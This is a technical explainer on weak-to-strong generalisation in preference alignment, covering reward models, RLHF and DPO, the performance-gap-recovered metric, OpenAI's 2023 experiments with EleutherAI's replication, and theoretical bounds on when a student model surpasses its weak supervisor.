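# Weak-to-strong generalisation in preference alignment: how reward models and policies trained on weak feedback behave on new data

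## Preference training, weak feedback and distribution shift

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, trained on the judgements of a less capable one, to become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They expected that people would eventually have to supervise AI systems whose work they could no longer check, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this problem with today's models, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future system.

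For language models, much of that supervision takes the form of preferences. A person or a model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A weak judge sometimes picks the wrong one, and the model trained on its choices is then used on prompts the judge never saw. How much the judge's errors harm the model's behaviour there depends partly on the method used to train on those choices.

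### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors who, among other things, ranked alternative outputs from the model on a set of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Comparing answers is easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two answers is safer.

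To learn from pairs, one needs a rule connecting them to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

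A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Engineers usually take a language model and add one layer that outputs a single number. For every pair in which A won, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model already scores A two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If it scores A two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores strongly towards the label. Adding five points to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a raw score doesn't measure a response's quality on an absolute scale. Researchers therefore test reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, where random guessing gets 50%.

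When the judge is itself a model, its label can be a probability. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, train their student reward models this way. If q is the supervisor's probability that A is better and p is the student's, the loss on that pair is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. The objective therefore asks for imitation, mistakes included. If the student ends up better than its supervisor, it does so by failing to copy perfectly, and failing in the right places.

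### From a reward model to a policy

A reward model only scores text. The model that writes the responses is the policy, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to write high-scoring ones. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually one called proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. What training maximises, averaged over prompts, is

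average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

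The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the new policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often. If the one-point lead was the reward model's mistake, the policy with the lower β will still choose A over B almost every time. This is one reason pairwise accuracy is a limited guide to how the finished policy will behave.

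RLHF can work very well with competent judges. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. But *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal

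r(y) = β log(π(y) / ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to response y. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for each pair in which A won:

−log σ( β log(π(A)/ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/ref(B)) )

Training raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the reference model. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss has no explicit KL term because the reference model within it imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

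DPO makes larger updates on pairs where the policy's implied ranking disagrees more strongly with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a version without it could make the model degenerate. When the labels are trustworthy, the weighting concentrates training on the pairs the policy gets wrong. But some of the strongest disagreements with a weak supervisor will be on pairs that the policy ranks correctly and the supervisor mislabelled, and DPO gives those pairs heavy weight too.

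### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Experiments on weak supervision need something to compare the student with. Burns and colleagues provided a three-model protocol for this, and most later work uses it.

1. Train a small model on trusted labels, then have it label examples held back from its own training. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
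3. Train the same large model on trusted labels instead. This is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do on the task with good supervision.

For preference data, Le and colleagues split each training set in half. The supervisor learns from trusted labels on one half and relabels the other half for the student.

All three models then take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

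PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor picks the better response in 60% of test pairs, the student in 66% and the ceiling in 75%, the student has gained 6 of a possible 15 points, so its PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on trusted ones. In OpenAI's first results, students recovered roughly half the gap on many language classification tasks and about a tenth on chat preferences.

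Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unstable when its denominator, the gap between the ceiling's accuracy and the supervisor's, is small. With the ceiling at 75% and the supervisor at 74.8%, a student at 75.4% has a PGR of 3, and a student at 74.4% has a PGR of −2. The two students differ by one percentage point, which is well within chance on a test of 1,000 pairs, where the standard error of a single accuracy is around 1.4 points.

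Published results include extreme PGR values that arise because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons between safer and less safe responses. The supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points, or about one of the 1,222 test pairs. The student scored 89.20%, which gives a PGR of 1,537.5%. On Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling 71.31% and the student 71.50%, so a gain of 0.45 points gives a PGR of 173%. Le and colleagues say they report the ratio for comparability with earlier work. They caution that it can take extreme values when the gap is small, and they also give the gain in percentage points.

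When the test data come from a different dataset than the training labels, the ceiling can score below the supervisor. In one transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen supervisor scored 59.43%, the ceiling 58.40% and one of the students 56.82%. PGR divides the student's gain over the supervisor (−2.61 points) by the ceiling's gain (−1.03 points), which gives about 2.5. A value that high would normally mean that the student beat the ceiling, but this student scored below both the ceiling and the supervisor. PGR is therefore of little use without the three accuracies, and should be given much weight only when the ceiling is clearly above the supervisor.

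The ratio also doesn't show what kind of model was tested. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning step and assumed that the goal was an accurate reward model. A PGR from their chat-preference experiment therefore measures how well a model ranks responses that someone else wrote, not how good a policy's own responses would be after training against that ranking.

### Three ways for feedback to be weak

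A judge who is right 70% of the time can be wrong in very different ways, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

Random noise is error without a pattern. For example, a tired annotator may click the wrong button, or an AI judge that samples its verdicts may give opposite answers for the same pair on different runs. Such noise mostly averages out. If 30% of labels flip at random, the other 70% are still correct, and a student with enough similar pairs can recover the underlying rule.

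A student can learn systematic errors because they follow a pattern. In Zhao's example, human annotators often favour detailed answers because terse ones tend to leave out important qualifications, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn that length itself is good. An AI judge might similarly favour a confident tone, whether or not the claims are true. More data from such a judge makes the problem worse. If the judge always picks the confident answer, it mislabels every pair in which the confident answer is wrong and the hesitant one is right, so there is no majority of correct labels for the student to recover.

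Ignorance is a different source of error. Someone with no medical training can only guess which of two answers about drug doses is correct, and a small model comparing two advanced proofs may likewise give each a probability near one half. Hard labels based on such guesses act like noise, but a soft label of 0.5 teaches the student that the two proofs are equally good, which is false. Ignorant judges also seldom guess evenly for long. They start to rely on something they can assess, such as length or polish, and their errors become systematic.

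Whether a student can learn a judge's bias depends on the student's input. Suppose an AI judge consistently favours whichever response came first in its prompt. If the experimenters shuffled the order and the student scores each response on its own, the student's input doesn't include the order, so the bias acts as noise in the training labels.

Burns and colleagues found direct evidence that the kind of error a supervisor makes affects how much the student improves on it. They built supervisors for a science quiz dataset that relied on only some of the internal features available to the student, so that the student could in principle reproduce every mistake. Those students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.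 In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks.

These were classification tasks with artificial errors, and the researchers say that random flips are a poor model of human error. Still, the results seem to show that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine what its student will learn, and that success with one kind of judge is only modest evidence about how another kind would do.

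### Three ways for the data to move

In the basic protocol, the supervisor labels examples from the dataset it was trained on, and the student is tested on that dataset too. In practice, the data rarely stays the same throughout. It can change at three points, and one hypothetical product can illustrate all three.

A pharmacy chain wants a chat assistant. Its pharmacists compare a few thousand pairs of short answers about colds, headaches and opening hours, and engineers train a small model on those comparisons. The small model will be the weak supervisor for a much larger one.

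**Labelling shift** occurs when the supervisor labels prompts unlike those it was trained on. Suppose pharmacists are too busy to label 50,000 pairs of answers about interactions between prescription drugs, so engineers have a small model do it. The model judged answers about cold remedies well enough, but its choices on drug interactions depend mostly on the tone of the answer. The labels are therefore unreliable before the large model is trained on them, and the small model's high score on cold remedies did not reveal the problem.

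**Deployment shift** occurs when the trained model is used on prompts or responses unlike those in its labelled data. Once the assistant is released, customers may ask about medicine for their dogs or paste in a long list of prescriptions to check. Even perfect labels on human drug interactions may not establish what makes a good answer about a dog. The large model may well have learned the answer from its original training on text, but it is uncertain whether preference training taught it to favour correct answers in general or only answers that look like good answers to the training questions.

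**Optimisation shift** comes from training itself and can occur even if the customers' questions stay the same. When the policy adds an extra warning to an answer, the reward model scores it a little higher, so warnings become more frequent. The labelled responses had one or two warnings each, but by the end of training the policy writes nine. No judge compared answers like that, so the reward model is extrapolating. Zhao treats this as a gap between the reward model's error rate on the responses used in the original comparisons and its error rate on the responses the optimised policy now writes. The harder the policy is optimised, the more the two sets of responses can differ.

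Labelling shift makes the labels worse, so training the student more carefully on the same labels may not help. Preparing the supervisor better would address the cause by improving the labels. Optimisation shift can be treated more directly by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues describe a pipeline that can repeat this step indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from earlier models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty also helps by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference on average, but the reward model may still be wrong about the outputs the policy moves towards.

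DPO is also vulnerable to distribution shift, although it trains no separate reward model. Its loss constrains the policy's probabilities only on the labelled responses, so probability removed from a rejected response may move to a response that appears in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues advise using pairs sampled from the reference model. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, they first train a substitute reference on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data. Coverage, which has its own formal theory, describes how well the labelled data represent the prompts the policy will receive and the responses it will write.

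### New questions or new tastes

All of this assumes that what makes one answer better than another stays the same, but sometimes it changes. Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same, from concept shift, in which the rule changes. If many customers start asking the pharmacy assistant about dogs, that is covariate shift, as long as they still want the same qualities in an answer, such as correctness and completeness. It is concept shift if customers now read on their phones and prefer two sentences to two paragraphs, even if they ask the same questions as before.

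A strong student may outperform its supervisor on new questions, because these have right answers and the student knows more. But knowledge of a subject such as pharmacology doesn't help it when people's preferences change, so someone has to provide new labels or an instruction to show what people now want.

Preferences also differ between groups at any one time. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns a model to a specific group of people, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Zhao adds that averaging over disagreement can hide a minority's serious objection. A reward model that disagrees with a second group of annotators may still predict the first group's preferences correctly.

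Experiments that train a reward model on one preference dataset and test it on another usually change both the prompts and the preferences behind the labels. The preferred responses average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People chose the preferred responses in Anthropic Helpful, while the labels in a third dataset, UltraFeedback, derive from evaluations by GPT-4. Le and colleagues, who test transfer among all three, acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling policies vary at once, and that their results do not show how much each contributes. When accuracy drops, the reward model may have learned something too narrow, or the new labels may reflect different preferences.

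## OpenAI's 2023 experiment on classification, chess and chat preferences

Researchers had long trained models on other models' labels, usually to make a small model copy a large one or to get more use from a few trusted labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the case where the student is much more capable than its teacher. They released their results in December 2023 and published them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The results were good on classification, mixed on chess and poor on chat preferences, which most resemble the data companies use to align their models.

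### Models and tasks

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They were base models, not trained to follow instructions. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The classification tasks came from 22 public datasets, counting four parts of one ethics benchmark separately. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, whether an answer to a science question is correct and whether an excuse is reasonable. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several items that each paired the question with one option. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong options so that guessing would score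 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities.

In the chess task, the models read the moves of a game as text and had to give the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then labelled another 50,000 with its own preferred moves, and the student trained on those labelled puzzles. The test used a further 5,000 puzzles.

The chat preferences were human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train reward models for ChatGPT. OpenAI trained a small reward model on half of them, used it to label the other half, and then trained a larger reward model on those labels for one epoch. The dataset is proprietary, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun this part of the experiment.

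Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against trusted labels many times while developing their methods, which can make the methods look better than they are. To limit this effect, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the classification datasets until the end.

### What plain training recovered

The researchers first trained students on the weak labels with no special technique, which they call naive fine-tuning.

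| Task | PGR after naive fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 classification datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat |

Students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting, but only slightly on chat preferences. Burns and colleagues plot reward-model accuracy on an axis from 60% to 72%. Even if a supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 72%, a PGR of 10% would mean a gain of only 1.2 percentage points.

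In the chess experiments, the pretraining data contained games between fairly strong players, so a large model could solve many puzzles before any fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR is calculated only from the performance of the student, its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels has made the student worse.

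Too much training also hurt reward models that were much larger than their supervisors. Their accuracy on trusted labels often rose at first, then fell well before they had seen all the data once. They were probably learning their supervisors' mistakes. They could not have been memorising examples, because they had not yet seen any of them twice. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect naive training to make models imitate their supervisors perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

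### The confidence loss

If the trouble is that students copy mistakes, one remedy is to let them disagree. The auxiliary confidence loss does this by mixing the student's own current answer into the training target. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) the supervisor's. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the same imitation loss that reward models use with soft labels. The term f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to a firm verdict, 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own verdict counts. The loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label:

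(1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Naive training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes". This avoids passing on the supervisor's error if the supervisor was wrong, but reinforces the student's error if the supervisor was right.

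The method therefore needs a student whose disagreements are usually correct. An untrained student's guesses may have little to do with the task, so the researchers raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also reset t for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes", to match the balanced datasets. This made little difference on most datasets but helped considerably on a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, which makes it a poor fit for choosing chess moves.

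On classification, the loss worked very well for large students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues also report nearly 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but put the naive result at about 50%. The improvement is therefore between 30 and 55 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

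The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mostly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, it matched the trusted labels more often than its own training labels. The loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it gave little or no benefit when student and supervisor were close in size. That fits the example above, since a student barely better than its supervisor gains less from relying on its own predictions. The later experiments on unfamiliar preference datasets test whether the loss still helps when the test prompts change.

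### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Chess students did well when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors but badly when they were much larger. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. They put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the largest student and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step.

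Bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students. With naive training, accuracy levelled off as the gap between student and supervisor widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved classification only slightly and reward modelling not at all. The researchers think this is because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less reason to avoid large steps. The chess results give some support to the old proposal of aligning a slightly superhuman model first and having it supervise the next, but the results on reward modelling, the task most like real preference training, give none.

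### Generative fine-tuning on the comparisons

The most effective technique for reward models was an extra training step before the student saw any weak labels. The researchers took the ChatGPT comparison data, discarded the preferences and trained the student to predict the text of the conversations. They included every response, even those that human raters had ranked worst, so the student could not learn from the choice of text which responses people preferred.

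The purpose was to make the task more salient, meaning easier to find among the model's existing internal representations. Earlier work had shown, for example, that a model trained to predict online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive, even without labels.

Generative fine-tuning also improves a reward model trained on trusted labels. Burns and colleagues therefore gave the ceiling model the same fine-tuning, and PGR still rose by "approximately 10-20%". They must mean percentage points, since a relative increase of that size would only take a PGR of 10% to 11 or 12%. Adding the increase to the naive result of about 10% gives a PGR of roughly 20 to 30%.

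The paper also gives a higher figure, 30 to 40%, for generative fine-tuning combined with early stopping on ground truth. For early stopping, the researchers repeatedly checked the student against the trusted test labels and used its best accuracy. They call this "cheating" because the trusted labels would not exist in the situation they are trying to imitate. Early stopping alone added about 5 points of PGR on chat preferences. The researchers note that picking the best of many noisy measurements may slightly overstate accuracy. The 30 to 40% is best read as an estimate of the result with a perfect stopping rule. It is not directly comparable with the classification results, which needed no trusted labels to train or stop the student.

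Even the gain from generative fine-tuning alone may be somewhat overstated, because some of the responses in the comparison data came from people or stronger models, and the student could learn from them what good answers look like. The researchers suggest removing this help by collecting responses only from weaker models, but they left that for future work. In their main comparisons, the student was a model of about GPT-3.5's level for reward modelling and GPT-4 for classification and chess.

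### Why chat preferences were harder

Burns and colleagues suggest that comparing two chat responses may not be a salient task for a base model, while judging a film review or a science answer is. They list the difference between the classification and reward-modelling results among their open questions.

Some evidence supports this. Generative fine-tuning, which was meant to increase salience, helped. On seven of the classification tasks, the largest models also in many cases did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as when fine-tuned on trusted labels. The models evidently already had the knowledge those tasks required and could use it easily, so training on weak labels needed to do little more than elicit it.

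In another experiment on classification data, the researchers froze the strong model and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With trusted labels, the probe reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% when the whole model was fine-tuned on those labels. The probe reached 78% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with trusted ones. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's own answers still contained many of the supervisor's errors. A small trusted dataset might therefore recover more correct answers than the model gives after training on weak labels alone, though the researchers did not report this test for chat preferences.

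Errors in the test labels seem a less promising explanation. Human raters disagree, so some of the test labels for chat preferences are presumably wrong, but random errors would not lower PGR by themselves. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling would score 70%, 75% and 80% on perfect labels, which is a PGR of 50%. If one test label in five is flipped at random, the scores become 62%, 65% and 68%. PGR is still 50%, although the measurement is noisier.

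Classification students also trained differently from reward models. They made two passes through the data and stopped when their agreement with held-out weak labels was best, while reward models made one pass with no early stopping. This can explain little of the difference in results, because stopping at the best point gained reward models only about 5 points.

The role of taste in preferences may also matter, since a more capable model has no special knowledge of taste. The theory of why students surpass their supervisors is relevant here, but the 2023 experiment did not test it.

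### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues name two main ways a small model supervising a large one differs from a person supervising a superhuman model. Both differences could make their results too optimistic.

The first is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' errors than the students in the experiment did. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on human judgements might then learn to predict the judge instead of using its own superior knowledge. The students had no comparable exposure to small models' writing. On all three tasks, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to fit those errors.

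When the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, the confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with the supervisor, did little to prevent imitation. Its average PGR was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. It helped on several individual tasks, but it seems to lose most of its value when the student can so easily copy the supervisor.

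OpenAI also trained students on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors on different examples. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. This is a concern for preference training, where length is one of the most likely sources of bias in a judge.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 family learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, and that text very probably included science questions much like those in the test. The weak labels may only have drawn out knowledge the student already had from pretraining. Human writing would contain no such examples of a superhuman model's best abilities, so those abilities may be harder to draw out.

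A small experiment with images addressed this concern. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for newer vision models pretrained on unlabelled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%, and another had a PGR of about 58%. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without label leakage. But this was again classification, and the paper has no equivalent result for judgements about chat responses.

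### Familiar data and no policy

In the main experiments, the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so there was no deployment shift. Burns and colleagues came closer to it in a side experiment on what they call easy-to-hard generalisation. They trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. They measured difficulty by Elo, the rating system for chess players, counting puzzles below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 as easy and those above 2,000 as hard. The models improved on puzzles somewhat beyond their training range, often up to about 1,500. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. All the training labels were correct, so the failure came from the change in difficulty alone.

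Results were better on classification, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the whole test, though adding harder examples generally raised accuracy. The researchers say it is unclear whether wrong labels or missing hard examples will be the more relevant problem in future. Human supervisors of a superhuman system would probably face both problems.

The experiment also did not include optimisation shift, because no one trained a policy on the reward models. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up under reinforcement learning. Their own reward models didn't reach a high PGR, so they could not easily have tested this. In 2023 they wrote that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, which they softened to "may scale poorly" in the conference version. The weaker wording fits the evidence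 better, because the experiment covered only the reward-modelling half of RLHF.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the classification experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B (about half a billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (about eight billion) as the student. The group used 25 datasets: the original 22, an extra version of one of them, and two new ones. All the models were nearly perfect on four datasets, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the 21 that could show a difference. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models, or on the supervisor and student coming from the same family.

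The improvements fared less well. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). If the loss made no difference, it would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time. It probably helped a little on most datasets and did more harm on some of the rest. However, the datasets overlap in content, so the number of wins is not strong evidence.

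EleutherAI's replication doesn't contradict the large gains OpenAI reported. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so its student used about 256 times as much training compute as its supervisor. OpenAI's largest gaps were many thousands of times wider, and in OpenAI's results the confidence loss had little effect at the sizes EleutherAI used. The replication is therefore only weak evidence for the confidence loss, and it didn't test the claim about very large gaps.

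EleutherAI also tested its own methods. In two rounds, it had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, but this brought no consistent improvement. Two other loss functions were not convincingly better than ordinary training, and using probes to filter or replace suspicious labels generally made results worse. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also argues that developers would need some trusted labels to check whether a particular student had generalised in the right direction, because results vary so much between tasks and model sizes.

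EleutherAI did not test bootstrapping, generative fine-tuning, chess or reward models, so its replication provides no evidence about OpenAI's weakest result. Later researchers still used the confidence loss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses it to train students from newer open models, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) includes it among several losses in a study that covers two public preference datasets, CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. Public datasets like these let researchers outside OpenAI examine weakly supervised reward models, and Le and colleagues later tested such models on preference datasets that had supplied none of the models' training labels.

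## Why a student can surpass its supervisor, and what preference data change

A student can beat its supervisor only if it doesn't copy some of the supervisor's mistakes, so theories of weak-to-strong generalisation try to explain what prevents this copying. Most of the proofs concern classification or predicting numbers, and their assumptions suggest where preference data might behave differently.

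### Correcting labels through similar inputs

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) separates two ways a student can improve on its supervisor. The student may correct the supervisor's wrong labels (pseudolabel correction), and it may also do well on inputs that the supervisor declined to label (coverage expansion).

A student is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to the input and its neighbours, which for text might be fluent paraphrases. Suppose a supervisor has labelled a positive film review negative, but has labelled most paraphrases of it correctly. If a student treats paraphrases alike, copying the mistake would make it get many correctly labelled reviews wrong, so it fits the labels better by correcting the mistake.

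This only works if wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this condition expansion and express it with a number c. For any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is right and robust, the share of all wrongly labelled inputs that neighbour the set must be at least c times the share of all correctly labelled inputs that the set contains. If c is 0.9, a set containing 80% of the correctly labelled inputs must neighbour at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones.

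Let α be the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and let D be the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. For a student that is robust everywhere, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

If α and D are both 20% and c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%, a guaranteed improvement. If c is 0.5, the bound is 25%, so improvement is not guaranteed. If c is 0.9 but the student is not robust on a tenth of the inputs, the bound is almost 20%, which barely guarantees an improvement. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that requires only that the student's predictions on most inputs match its predictions on most of their neighbours, but it needs a stricter form of expansion.

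For unlabelled inputs, the condition is that any large set of the student's mistakes has enough correctly labelled neighbours. A robust mistake on an unlabelled review is also a mistake on its labelled neighbours, and it raises D wherever those labels are correct. A student that fits the labels well can therefore make only a few such mistakes. The main theorem also requires large sets of correct answers on unlabelled inputs to have enough wrongly labelled neighbours, which makes the bound much tighter.

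Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence-embedding model. The figures below are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
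| Measured expansion for label correction (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error on labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

As the theory predicts, the student corrected labels where expansion was high and not where it was low. It also did far better than guessing on the reviews without labels. These results come from one small dataset, and the researchers estimated c with a heuristic that may miss the worst cases.

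The kind of student matters too. A student whose only input is word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and its neighbours might be paraphrases of those responses. If a supervisor mislabels a pair because of its phrasing, it may well label a paraphrase correctly. But if it lacks the relevant knowledge, for example that two drugs interact dangerously, it will probably mislabel every paraphrase of that comparison. The student would then have few correctly labelled neighbours to learn from, and expansion would fail on the questions where the supervisor lacks the knowledge to answer.

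### When disagreement equals gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start instead from what the student can represent. They treat each model as a fixed representation with a simple trainable layer on top, and the task is to predict a number. Errors are mean squared differences. The difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions is the misfit, and the main result is

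student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. In the geometric proof, the functions available to the student form a region that contains the truth, and the supervisor lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

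Suppose a student cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of answer and must give them the same score. Both deserve a 4, but the supervisor gives one kind 4 and the other 6. The student fits these scores best by giving both 5. In mean squared error, the supervisor is off by 2 and the student by 1, so the student gains 1. This equals the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's. If the supervisor had given both kinds 6, the student would have copied it, with no misfit and no gain.

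The inequality needs several assumptions besides squared loss:

- The student's available functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer, but not in general if it changes the whole network.
- One of those functions is the truth (the "realisability" assumption).
- The student finds the best fit to the supervisor over the whole data distribution.

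Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the sample grows. Realisability matters most for interpreting disagreement between student and supervisor. If the true scores for the two kinds of answer had been 4 and 6, the supervisor would have been perfect, and the student's misfit of 1 would all have been error. The researchers saw this reversal in simulations when they swapped the models' roles, and again when they gave both models little pretraining data, which left the larger network with the worse representation.

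In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain followed the misfit closely but not exactly. On one dataset, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error predicted an error of 0.90 for the best student, but its actual error was 1.07. On another, the prediction was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Ranking students by this prediction still identified the best one on two of the three datasets. But the prediction requires the supervisor's true error, which developers would need trusted labels to measure.

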